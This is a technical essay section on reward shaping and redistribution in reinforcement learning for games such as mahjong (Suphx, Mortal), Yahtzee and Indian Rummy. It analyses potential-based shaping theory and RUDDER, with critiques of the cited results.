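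| Player | Games | Stable rank | First place | Last place | Deal-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 6.59 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 12.16% |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 6.64 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 11.42% |
| Top humans | 8,031 | 7.46 | 28.0% | 20.5% | not given |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 8.74 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 10.06% |

Suphx was also the first program to reach 10 dan, and it ranked above 99.99% of Tenhou's rated players. On the reward scale used here, its placements earn an average of 13.5 points per game, compared with 9.6 for the top human players. With a standard deviation of 84 points per game, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. The human average is less reliable than it appears, because these players played mostly in the phoenix room and only occasionally in the expert room.

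Most of Suphx's lead comes from avoiding last place. If it had finished last as often as the top humans, with its own shares of first and second places unchanged, its stable rank would have been about 7.8. A reward that includes the heavy penalty for last place should encourage Suphx to avoid it, and the low deal-in rate is consistent with this.

But the online result cannot be credited to the predictor alone. The version on Tenhou was RL-2 after about 2.5 million training games, so it also had oracle guiding and a million more games than the agents in the ablation. It had started from networks that imitated top players, who also avoid last place. Its inputs included more than 100 hand-designed features that estimate which winning hands each discard could lead to. A fixed rule against winning the last round if it would still finish fourth also helps it slightly to avoid last place. No version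 without the predictor played on Tenhou, so the predictor's separate effect there cannot be measured.

Suphx achieved this result without one of its components, which Tenhou's time limit for each move made impractical online. At the start of a round, the program can simulate 100,000 continuations from its own hand and adjust its policy to them before playing. In offline tests on a few hundred starting hands, the adjusted version of RL-2 won 66% of the time against the unadjusted one.

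### A mixed reward in Shangrao mahjong

*Optimizing Reward Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Mahjong AI*, a later study, tried the same type of predictor in Shangrao mahjong, a regional Chinese variant played two against two. It combines three sources of reward. The first is the result of the hand, with 3 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, multiplied according to the composition of the hand. The second comes from a network trained on expert games, which rewards moves that an expert would play. The third comes from a two-layer GRU that forecasts the chance of winning and the score, and is based on the change in the forecast from one step to the next. The agent also receives a bonus when the forecast matches the outcome.

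Over 10,000 games, the agent with the mixed reward averaged 5.68 points. The baseline trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, averaged 5.24. The mixed agent also learned faster. It reached a 30% win rate in 15 days, while another reinforcement learning baseline took 35 days. Its win rate in the main evaluation was 26.56%, so the 30% probably comes from a different test.

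The gain of 0.44 points, about 8%, could have come from any part of the mixture. The expert network gives feedback on every move, which might speed up learning considerably even without a forecast of the result. The forecast might have contributed most of the gain or none of it, or might even have made the agent play worse while the other parts made up for the loss. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing more agents, each with one component removed, as in the comparison of RL-basic and RL-1.

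The mixture also changes the agent's objective. In Suphx, the round rewards add up to the game reward, apart from any error in the first and last predictions. In the Shangrao study, the agent gets extra reward for playing like an expert, even where another move would be better, and for outcomes that match the forecast. Average score is a reasonable test of whether the mixture helps overall, but a higher score does not show that the predicted changes were a good reward.

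### Mahjong programs in 2026

Suphx no longer has the best record in Japanese mahjong. LuckyJ, a program from Tencent AI Lab, reached 10 dan on Tenhou in 2023 with a reported stable rank of about 10.7, compared with 8.74 for Suphx. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) nevertheless still calls Suphx the strongest program for the game. Mortal has no official Tenhou rating because, according to Equim in Mortal's *FAQ*, Tenhou refused it an account on the grounds that an individual, not a company, had developed it. Nishimori and colleagues credit NAGA with Tenhou's highest rank, but its makers, Dwango Media Village, say the highest it has reached is eight dan. The two accounts may refer to different versions.

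Researchers now mostly measure new programs against Mortal, whose code anyone can download. In *Text Is the Bottleneck*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 4.9 million parameters to copy Mortal's decisions. The transformer chose the same move as Mortal 94.7% of the time, and its average placement over 1,000 games against three copies of Mortal was 2.51, where 2.5 means equal strength. Xu points out that this is roughly the ceiling for imitation, since even a perfect copy would only match Mortal. Small language models that received the position as text did worse, with average placements between 2.95 and 3.20. A player making random legal moves averaged 3.90.

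Improving on Mortal has proved difficult. Several projects use conservative Q-learning, which learns action values from logs and keeps the values low for actions that rarely appear in them. *Mortal S42* combined this method with predicting the next placement. Over 20,000 games, its average placement was 0.017 better than its immediate predecessor's, with a 95% interval from 0.042 better to 0.009 worse. Mateces's program learned from about 1.38 million games. In a 4,000-game test, its average placement was 2.492, worse than the older Mortal version's 2.419.

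Self-play has not reliably closed the gap either. The *TanyaoDojo* project reports four failed attempts in a row to improve an imitation-trained program with reinforcement learning. In one, the developers trained the network that estimates values with all four hands visible, which cut its prediction error about a hundredfold. After 800 million steps, the player scored 8.38 points a game below Mortal, compared with 5.07 below for a program of the same size that had only imitated human players. The margins of error are wide enough that the true decline could be close to zero, but much better predictions clearly had not produced a much better player. The developers suspect the problem is in how the advantages change the policy, not in the value estimates.

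## When round rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

In the TanyaoDojo project, much better predictions did not produce a better player. Conversely, under certain conditions, a program that learns from poor predictions still ends up with the right strategy. These conditions concern how the program adds up its round rewards and don't require the predictor to be accurate.

### Why errors in the predictions cancel

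Write $\Phi_k$ for the prediction after round $k$ and $\Phi_0$ for the prediction before the first round, which is a constant. After the last round the payout is known, so the training program can use it in place of the last prediction and set $\Phi_K = R$. The round rewards of the game then add up to

$$(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+(R-\Phi_{K-1}) = R-\Phi_0 .$$

The predictions from $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_{K-1}$ all cancel, so this is a telescoping sum. If $\Phi_0$ is 0, the total is exactly the game reward. Any other constant shifts every game's total by the same amount, which doesn't change which strategy is best.

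The round rewards add up to the same total however inaccurate the predictions are. If a faulty predictor had produced −50, 200 and 3 in the worked game, instead of 30, 10 and 70, the round rewards would have been −50, +250, −197 and +87, which still add up to 90.

The same cancellation happens when a learner adds up its rewards from round $k$ to the end, which gives $R-\Phi_{k-1}$. Since $\Phi_{k-1}$ depends only on earlier rounds, it acts as a baseline for every decision in round $k$ and leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Subtracting an accurate prediction removes most of the noise from earlier rounds, while an inaccurate one removes less or even adds some, which slows learning.

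### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a more general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Shaping can easily go wrong. When Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle toward a goal but didn't punish it for steering away, it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

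*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each such pair and can collect more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

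The remedy is to assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and to add the change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=1$ and a potential that rises by 3 at each step toward the goal, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. The theorem of Ng and colleagues states that a policy is optimal for the reward $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal for $R$ alone. Without discounting, the task must also be certain to end, and the potential must be zero once it has.

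The proof uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available in the next state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ and playing optimally afterwards, then

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R+\underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{F}+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

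This is the Bellman equation for the reward $R+F$, and $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ solves it. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. As Klassen notes, the values of any other policy shift in the same way, so a policy that is nearly optimal for one reward is also nearly optimal for the other.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

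The theorem applies to mahjong if the state includes the record of earlier rounds and the potential changes only when a round ends. The shaping reward is then zero during a round and equals the round reward at its end. The theorem also suggests why a prediction of the payout is a good potential. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the value of the state under optimal play, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so a learner can recognise good moves without looking far ahead.

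### Adding a reward and replacing one

Ng and colleagues add shaping to the original reward, while Li and colleagues replace the game reward with the changes in prediction. With $\gamma=1$, the totals for a game are

$$\text{adding: } R+\Phi_K-\Phi_0, \qquad \text{replacing: } \Phi_K-\Phi_0 .$$

Adding round rewards to the game reward leaves the best strategy unchanged if the last potential is 0. Replacing the game reward with round rewards does too if the last potential equals the payout, $R$. The two schemes are then identical, because the last round's reward is $R-\Phi_{K-1}$ in both and the other round rewards are the same. But if a program drops the game reward and also sets the last potential to 0, every game has the same total reward, so the program can't learn which strategies are better.

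A fixed bonus for points in mahjong distorts the leader's choice in the last round only because the player keeps the bonus when the game ends. A player's point total is a function of the state, so a bonus of 10 per thousand points is a change in potential. If the training program took back the accumulated bonus at the end of the game, the leader would again do better to concede the low-scoring hand.

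*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a delayed reward by using an LSTM to spread it over the steps that led to it. The paper calls two reward schemes return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected total under both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected totals also agree for each individual sequence of states and actions. The strict form implies the weaker one because the probability of a sequence depends on the policy and the rules of the game, not on the rewards.

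Theorem 1 of Arjona-Medina and colleagues states that redistributing a reward in this way preserves the optimal policies. This is because an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, and redistribution does not change the totals. To keep the totals unchanged even when its network is imperfect, RUDDER adds a final correction equal to the real return minus the rewards already given. In mahjong, replacing the last prediction with the final reward has the same effect. They also show that potential-based shaping is a special case of redistribution if the first potential and the discounted last potential are zero.

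### Unpinned endings, discounts and changing predictors

The guarantee fails if the network's last prediction replaces the real payout. Suppose 100 points separate third place from fourth at the end of a game. The payouts are 0 for third and −135 for fourth, but a network that has learned a smooth function of the scores might predict −65 and −70. A learner that receives the prediction then gains only 5 by escaping last place, instead of 135. Li and colleagues do not say whether they substituted the real payout after the last round. Ogami did, and the substitution has no drawback.

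Discounting also breaks the cancellation if the round reward is the plain difference $\Phi_k-\Phi_{k-1}$. With a factor of $\gamma$ per round, the total becomes

$$\gamma^{K-1}R-\Phi_0+(1-\gamma)\big(\Phi_1+\gamma\Phi_2+\dots+\gamma^{K-2}\Phi_{K-1}\big).$$

The last term rewards the player for holding positions with high predictions, whatever the final result. For example, suppose two players both finish first after four rounds, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi_0=0$. If the first three predictions are all 80 for one player and all 10 for the other, their discounted totals are 87.3 and 68.3. The learner would then prefer an early lead to a late one. It can avoid this by leaving rewards undiscounted, or by using $\gamma\Phi_k-\Phi_{k-1}$ with the same $\gamma$ that it applies to its other rewards.

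The total reward can change if the predictor keeps learning during self-play. Suppose the network predicts 30 after round one, but after a training update it predicts 45 for the same position. If the prediction after round two is 70, the reward for that round could be $70-30=40$, using the old prediction, or $70-45=25$, using the updated one. Using the updated prediction makes the total 15 points lower.

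Devlin and Kudenko (2012) prove in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that a changing potential leaves the best strategy unchanged if the learner always uses the value from the time it visited the state, which is 30 here. Each number then enters the sum twice with opposite signs, as with a fixed potential. They illustrate this with random potentials that never settle. The issue probably doesn't arise in Suphx, since Li and colleagues trained the predictor on human logs before using it in self-play.

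The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers a single learner, but mahjong has four players. Earlier work that Devlin and Kudenko summarise extends the theorem to several learners. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping shifts all of a player's totals by the same constant, so the best reply to those policies stays the same. The game therefore keeps its Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. However, shaping may change which equilibrium the players reach, because it influences what they try while learning.

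### Treating one round as the whole task

The most important condition is that the learner adds up its rewards to the end of the game. Many programs could reasonably skip this, because round rewards are meant for judging each round separately.

Suppose a player starts a round with a predicted final result of 42 and has two options. Option A leads to a position with a predicted result of 50, but the player will average only 40 from there. Option B leads to a position where the predicted result and the actual average are both 45.

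| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the round | 42 | 42 |
| Prediction after the round | 50 | 45 |
| Reward for this round | +8 | +3 |
| Average of all later round rewards | −10 | 0 |
| Average sum to the end of the game | −2 | +3 |

A learner that treats the round as the whole task picks A, because 8 is more than 3, and playing more games only reinforces this wrong choice. A learner that sums rewards over the game picks B, because lower rewards in later rounds, when the game goes worse than predicted, cancel the predictor's error of 10 in A's favour.

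Summing protects the learner from the predictor's errors, but it adds noise, so the learner can't also get the full reduction in noise. In the simple model of ten independent rounds, the sum to the end of the game has on average 5.5 times the variance of a single round's reward.

A compromise is to multiply later rewards by $\lambda$ for each round that passes, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If A's error appears in the next round, A scores $8-10\lambda$ and B scores 3, so the learner correctly chooses B when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. If the error takes four rounds to appear, even $\lambda=0.8$ is too low, since A scores $8-10\cdot 0.8^4\approx 3.9$, which is still higher than B's 3.

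Li and colleagues do not say which of these Suphx does. Their training formula multiplies the gradient for each discard by an advantage, but they do not explain how they estimate the advantage or whether it includes rewards from later rounds. They write that it is better to measure the performance of each round separately, which suggests single-round training. The position in which RL-1 folds a good hand does not show which method they used, because it comes from the last round, where both methods give the same result. If Suphx did train on single rounds, its success depended on the accuracy of its predictor, and the theorem does not guarantee that the round rewards left the best strategy unchanged.

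The distinction also appears as a setting in current software. Nishimori and colleagues built a mahjong simulator that can end an episode after one round, up to four rounds, or up to eight. A program that learned from predicted round rewards in the one-round mode would never receive the later rewards that correct option A.

### Round rewards and critics

Many policy-gradient programs already contain a network that predicts the final result. This network, the critic, estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, and the program compares successive estimates to judge an action. The comparison is called the temporal-difference error:

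$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

In a game without discounting or rewards before the end, this reduces to $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which has the same form as a round reward.

A critic learns from the program's own games during training and keeps adjusting as the policy changes, whereas the outcome predictor in Suphx learned beforehand from the games of strong human players. The program can also use the temporal-difference error directly as an estimate of the advantage, while with round rewards it still has to work out the advantages.

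The difference disappears if a program uses each round reward as the advantage of every discard in that round. The program then has a critic whose estimates never change, and it will keep choosing option A. An ordinary critic's estimates would also favour A at first, but after enough games its estimate for the position would fall from 50 toward 40.

If a program combines round rewards with a critic, the critic learns only the part of the value that the predictor does not already cover, $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. With $\gamma=1$, an exact critic gives

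$$\delta=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\big(V(s')-\Phi(s')\big)-\big(V(s)-\Phi(s)\big)=V(s')-V(s)$$

before the last round. The predictor has dropped out completely, so once the critic is accurate the round rewards no longer make any difference. They can help only earlier in training.

### Shaping as a head start

For one class of learners, Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes this exact. Q-learning keeps a table of action values and, after each step, moves one entry toward the reward plus the best value in the next state. Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts from the values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives none. At the first step, both find the same error in their current estimate:

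$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_0(s',a')-Q_0(s,a).$$

The two potentials come from the shaping reward for the first learner and from the table for the second. Both learners make the same correction, so their tables still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, and the argument repeats at every later step. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values. Nearly all common methods do this, including always taking the best action, or usually taking it and occasionally choosing at random.

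A fixed potential is therefore a set of initial guesses, and bad guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose values start too low may need exponentially many steps to first find a goal. In tasks without chance, values that start too high avoid this delay.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tests a 25-by-25 grid in which the potential is the true value of each state under optimal play. Even with this ideal potential, whether the agent could easily recognise the best actions depended entirely on its initial value estimates. It learned fastest when these were slightly pessimistic, because the estimate for the first good action it tried then rose above the estimates for all the others.

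The equivalence requires both learners to receive the same sequence of samples, a condition that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. A policy network has no table of values to initialize, so shaping may be the easier way to give it prior knowledge. Devlin and Kudenko show that no choice of initial values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during training, because those values are set before the changes occur.

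### A learned potential in Yahtzee

Solo Yahtzee is a useful test because perfect play is known to average 254.59 points. A game has 13 turns. In each, the player rolls five dice up to three times, choosing which to keep, and then enters the result in one of 13 categories. Six of these, called the upper section, count ones, twos and so on up to sixes. A player who scores at least 63 points there, the total from three dice of each number, earns a 35-point bonus.

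Pape (2026) trained several programs to play *Yahtzee*. After each of the 39 decisions, they received the change in total score as a reward, so the rewards already added up to the final score. The difficulty was the bonus, which requires planning over the whole game.

| Player | Training games | Mean score | Bonus rate | Yahtzee rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal play | none | 254.59 | 68.12% | 33.74% |
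| A2C | 1,000,000 | 241.78 | 24.93% | 34.05% |
| A2C | 250,000 | 230.38 | 11.37% | 31.08% |
| PPO | 250,000 | 230.20 | 19.71% | 24.87% |
| REINFORCE, whole game | 1,000,000 | 203.73 | 6.44% | 10.61% |
| REINFORCE, single turn | 500,000 | 201.48 | 0.89% | 19.63% |

A2C, or advantage actor-critic, uses the temporal-difference error as its advantage. Its best version scored 241.78 over 100,000 test games, about 5% below the optimum. (Pape's abstract gives this figure as a median, but the results give it as a mean.) The missing bonuses account for $0.432\cdot 35\approx 15.1$ points a game, more than the entire shortfall of 12.8, so the program must have scored slightly more than optimal play in the rest of the game. It matched the optimal rate of Yahtzees, five dice of the same number, but tended to enter good rolls of fives and sixes in the lower section instead of using them toward the bonus.

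The program in the last row learned only to maximise the score of the current turn, and it earned the bonus in fewer than one game in a hundred. Its mean score was still close to that of the REINFORCE program trained to maximise the score of the whole game, because most good moves in Yahtzee are also good for the current turn.

To help A2C learn the bonus, Pape added an output to the network that predicts the final upper-section score $U$, scaled as $U/63-1$. The potential converts this prediction $\hat U$ back into points:

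$$\Phi(s)=35\cdot\operatorname{clamp}\big(63(\hat U+1),\,0,\,63\big),$$

where the clamp restricts the value to between 0 and 63. As printed, the potential can reach $35\cdot 63=2{,}205$, although the bonus is only 35. A division by 63 seems to be missing. The printed range of the scaled score is also wrong. The highest possible upper-section score is 105, so the range should end at 2/3, not 5/3. These may be mistakes only in the paper and not in the program, but they make it hard to judge how strong the shaping really was.

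Pape varied the strength of the shaping reward and the weight of the prediction in training. Shaping helped the program learn the bonus faster, but at very high strengths the program neglected the lower section, especially Yahtzees. Pape suggests that the learned potential broke Ng and colleagues' guarantee that shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a potential can change during training without breaking this guarantee, if the program uses the same prediction for a state when entering and leaving it.

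Another possible cause is that the potential was not set to zero after the last turn, a step Pape does not mention. The program would then keep an extra reward for upper-section points. On the corrected scale this is $35/63\approx 0.56$ for each point up to 63, multiplied by the strength of the shaping. At ten times the normal strength, three extra sixes would earn an extra reward of 100, twice the value of a Yahtzee. This would produce the behaviour Pape saw, although large shaping rewards could also have made training unstable.

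The paper also gives conflicting values for the discount factor, 1 in the text and 0.99 for A2C in the list of settings. At 0.99, a 35-point bonus that arrives 38 decisions later counts as only about 24 points, which may partly explain why the bonus rate was low even without shaping.

Pape did 481 training runs, but usually only one per configuration, and explored the settings with 250,000 games each. Some of the differences between shaping strengths may therefore be due to chance. The breakdown at high strengths is probably real, because play changed so completely, but the size of the benefit at lower strengths is uncertain.

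### A potential from the rules of Indian Rummy

A designer can avoid a learned potential if the rules already measure progress. In the two-player game of Indian Rummy, each player tries to arrange 13 cards into valid sequences and sets. Cards that fit into neither are deadwood, worth up to 10 points each, so a hand can contain at most 130 points of it. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a PPO program with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and added shaping with the potential

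$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{\text{deadwood}}{130}.$$

This potential requires no expert games and stays fixed during training. But it measures only the state of the player's own hand, whereas a predictor of the payout can also use the opponents' scores.

Mohan states that the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the rewards telescope to $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. This conclusion holds only if the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is the same in every game, but here it depends on the cards left in the player's hand. If we ignore the discount and the constant starting potential, a player who loses with 65 points of deadwood receives −1.5, and one who loses with 13 receives −1.1.

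This difference can change which strategy is better. Suppose a bold strategy wins half its games and has 90 points of deadwood when it loses, while a cautious one wins 48% and has 20 points when it loses. Without shaping, the bold strategy is better, with an average reward of 0 compared with −0.04. With shaping, if winners end with no deadwood, the averages are about −0.35 and −0.12, so the program would learn the cautious strategy. That might be desirable in games where the loser is penalized for deadwood, but it is not the objective Mohan set.

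The discount factor adds a smaller distortion. The program uses $\gamma=0.99$, but the shaping formula omits $\gamma$, so the program incurs a small penalty at every step for holding deadwood. Over 40 steps with an average of 65 points of deadwood, the penalty totals about 0.17, or a sixth of the reward for a win. This encourages the program to arrange its cards quickly, which is usually good play anyway.

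In practice the shaping seems to have helped. Mohan trained a second program without it and compared their win rates against rule-based opponents:

| Opponent | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| MinScoreAgent | 66.9% | 63.9% |
| MinScoreOppAgent | 68.5% | 63.6% |
| MinDistAgent | 57.2% | 54.7% |
| MinDistScoreAgent | 55.7% | 52.9% |
| MinDistOppAgent | 53.9% | 52.2% |

The first two opponents, which were also used in training, try to reduce their deadwood. The other three search for the fewest card changes needed to win. Shaping improved the result against all five, by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points. Against an opponent that plays at random, both versions won more than 99% of games. The version without shaping was trained only once, and Mohan acknowledges that this may partly explain differences of a few points. The program also played only single rounds, so it never had to decide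 whether reducing its deadwood was worth risking a lead built up over several deals.

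## Redistributing rewards within a sequence: prediction and cause

Suphx receives one reward for all its discards in a round. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published two years before Suphx, instead uses a sequence model to predict the final result after every action, and rewards each action by the change in that prediction. This greatly speeds up learning on some tasks. However, a change in the prediction shows only that the expected result has changed. The action at that step may not have caused the change.

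### RUDDER step by step

RUDDER repeats five steps:

1. The agent plays complete episodes (an episode is one run of a task, such as a game). During parts of some episodes, it chooses at random among all actions to which its policy gives more than a minimal probability, so that it comes across distant rewards more often.
2. The program saves episodes with surprising returns in a buffer. It trains most often on those that the network predicts worst.
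3. An LSTM reads the states and actions in order and, at every step, predicts the return of the whole episode.
4. Each step receives the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. At the end, the program adds the correction that makes the total equal the actual return.
5. The agent learns from these rewards with an ordinary method such as Q-learning or PPO.

The fourth step is the same calculation as in Suphx. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two techniques that trace the final prediction back through the network to its inputs. Both use information from later in the sequence, which tends to make the rewards noisier, so they prefer taking differences between consecutive predictions.

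The two predictors differ more in their training. Suphx's loss counts the prediction after every round equally. In the version of RUDDER for Atari video games, the main loss is the error of the last prediction, and the average error over all steps has a tenth of its weight. Luck can no longer change the return much near the end of an episode, so an error there clearly shows that the network has failed to remember something important. Arjona-Medina and colleagues had first tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function, but this failed because returns vary too much at the start of an episode. When RUDDER had already solved one of the test tasks, the LSTM's errors were still too large for its predictions to work as values.

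The buffer can also hold games played by human experts. A good move in a lost game can still receive a positive reward, because the later mistakes that lost the game receive negative ones.

### The optimal redistribution

Many redistributions keep the total the same, but they do not all make learning equally easy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. They prove that this is equivalent to

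$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t] = Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the redistributed reward for step $t$ and $Q$ is the action value in the original task. One direction is easy to see. The original task pays nothing before the end, so $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ is the average of $Q(s_t,a_t)$ over everything that can happen next. Seen from step $t-1$, the expected reward for the next step is therefore zero, and the same holds for all later steps.

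*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) shows the effect with a small task based on an example from the RUDDER paper. An agent sees the brand of a broken watch, one of four, and decides whether to repair it. None of its later actions matter. Each of the next 50 steps has a 5% chance of a transport problem that costs 7, and the agent receives the profit at the end. With Selvakumar's settings, repairing earns an average of 3.5 for two brands and loses an average of 1.5 for the other two. The transport problems alone give the profit a standard deviation of almost 11, so a single sale is weak evidence of whether the repair was a good idea.

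An optimal redistribution immediately gives 3.5 for deciding to repair a profitable brand and 0 for leaving the watch alone. Each later step earns +0.35 if nothing goes wrong and −6.65 if there is a transport problem, so its average reward is zero. The noise still affects the total but no longer affects the reward for the decision.

The agent can then find the best action in a state by comparing only the average immediate rewards. The subtracted term, $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, works as a baseline because it does not depend on the choice of $a_t$. Optimal redistribution is also the condition under which a learner can safely treat a single round as the whole task, because it leaves no hidden losses in later rounds.

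The condition holds for one policy at a time, because an action's value depends on how the agent plays afterwards. RUDDER's LSTM, unlike Suphx's predictor, therefore keeps learning from the agent's own episodes.

Without redistribution, temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learners have trouble with long delays for different reasons. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate only part of the way toward the next one. If it moves a tenth of the way, the first correction from a final reward of 100 is 10 at the last step, 1 at the step before and 0.1 at the step before that. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the delay. A Monte Carlo learner, which averages complete returns, avoids this problem, but every later chance event in the game adds noise to its estimates.

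### Results on small tasks and Atari games

One of RUDDER's test tasks, called The Choice, resembles the watch repair. The first action decides whether the agent gets a bonus at the end, and random events that the agent can't influence then add noise to the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran each method 100 times and counted the episodes it needed before it reliably chose the right first action:

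| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, while that of the other two methods grows steadily.

In a second task, Trace-Back, only the first two moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed between 1,000 and 1,200 episodes and Q-learning about 187,000. Ordinary potential-based shaping needed at least 170,000, and the best variant, in which the potential also depends on the action, needed about 36,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain that shaping leaves the original reward at the end, so the learner still has to propagate it back to the first moves. But they built the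 potentials from RUDDER's predictions and rewards. None of the potentials was the expected future reward, which would have left almost nothing to propagate. They also left out Monte Carlo learning, which they say solves this task very quickly.

In their main test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to a PPO program and trained it on 52 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game and three random starts. The program gave the redistributed rewards more weight the better the LSTM predicted the return. With RUDDER, its final score was higher in 29 games and lower in 23, a split that could easily be due to chance. The improvement is clearest in the first four games below, which they selected for their delayed rewards. The other three are among the failures they analysed.

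| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 |

In Bowling, the player scores only after the ball has rolled down the lane, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. In Hero, the LSTM's predictions changed at steps unrelated to the result, which produced spurious rewards. In Q*bert, the LSTM overfitted to the first levels.

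Selvakumar reimplemented RUDDER for the watch task and compared it with a simpler method, which tests which parts of the state the agent's action affects, then averages the complete return for each brand and choice. Over 20 runs, the simpler method needed a mean of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The difference is statistically significant, but the task suits the simpler method because it has only one real decision, so the return doesn't need to be divided among steps.

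Most of the simpler method's learning time also comes from its settings. It tries both choices at least 60 times for each brand, which takes 480 episodes, and the success rate is an average over the last 750 episodes. Even if it made perfect decisions after the trial period, it would need about 1,150 episodes to pass the test, and 19 of the 20 runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221. RUDDER was slower because it had to train an LSTM before its rewards were useful.

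### Explaining away

The failure in Double Dunk has a different cause. In many tasks, a later state contains the effect of an earlier action, so a network can predict the return from the later state alone and never learn that the action mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

For example, suppose an agent walks past a key, which it may pick up, and then reaches a door. The return is 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't, and the state always shows whether it has the key. A network that has to be right only at the end can learn a simple rule: predict 1 for an agent at the door with the key, and 0 otherwise. A second network sees only what changes from one step to the next. For an episode in which the agent picks up the key, the two networks could produce the following rewards:

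| Step | Event | Prediction from the state | Reward | Prediction from changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks up the key | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Walks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Reaches the door | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks predict the return perfectly at the end, and both sets of rewards add up to 1, so the best strategy is the same with either. But the first network leaves the reward where it was, so the agent still has to learn by itself that the key mattered.

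RUDDER addresses this problem with the second network. At the door, the change from the previous step looks the same with or without the key, so the LSTM can predict the return only if it remembers when the key appeared. The theory assumes that the changes are statistically independent, so a later change contains no information about an earlier one. Atari games do not meet this assumption. In the Atari experiments, the LSTM received the difference between consecutive frames together with the current frame, which may still show the effects of earlier actions. The smaller loss terms, which reward good predictions at every step, encourage the network to store important events early, but this does not always work and failed in Double Dunk.

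Suphx's predictor also takes the accumulated score as input, which contains the effects of earlier rounds. This should do little harm, because the loss trains the prediction after every round. If the predictions didn't reflect a large lead until the last round, the loss would be high in all the rounds before it.

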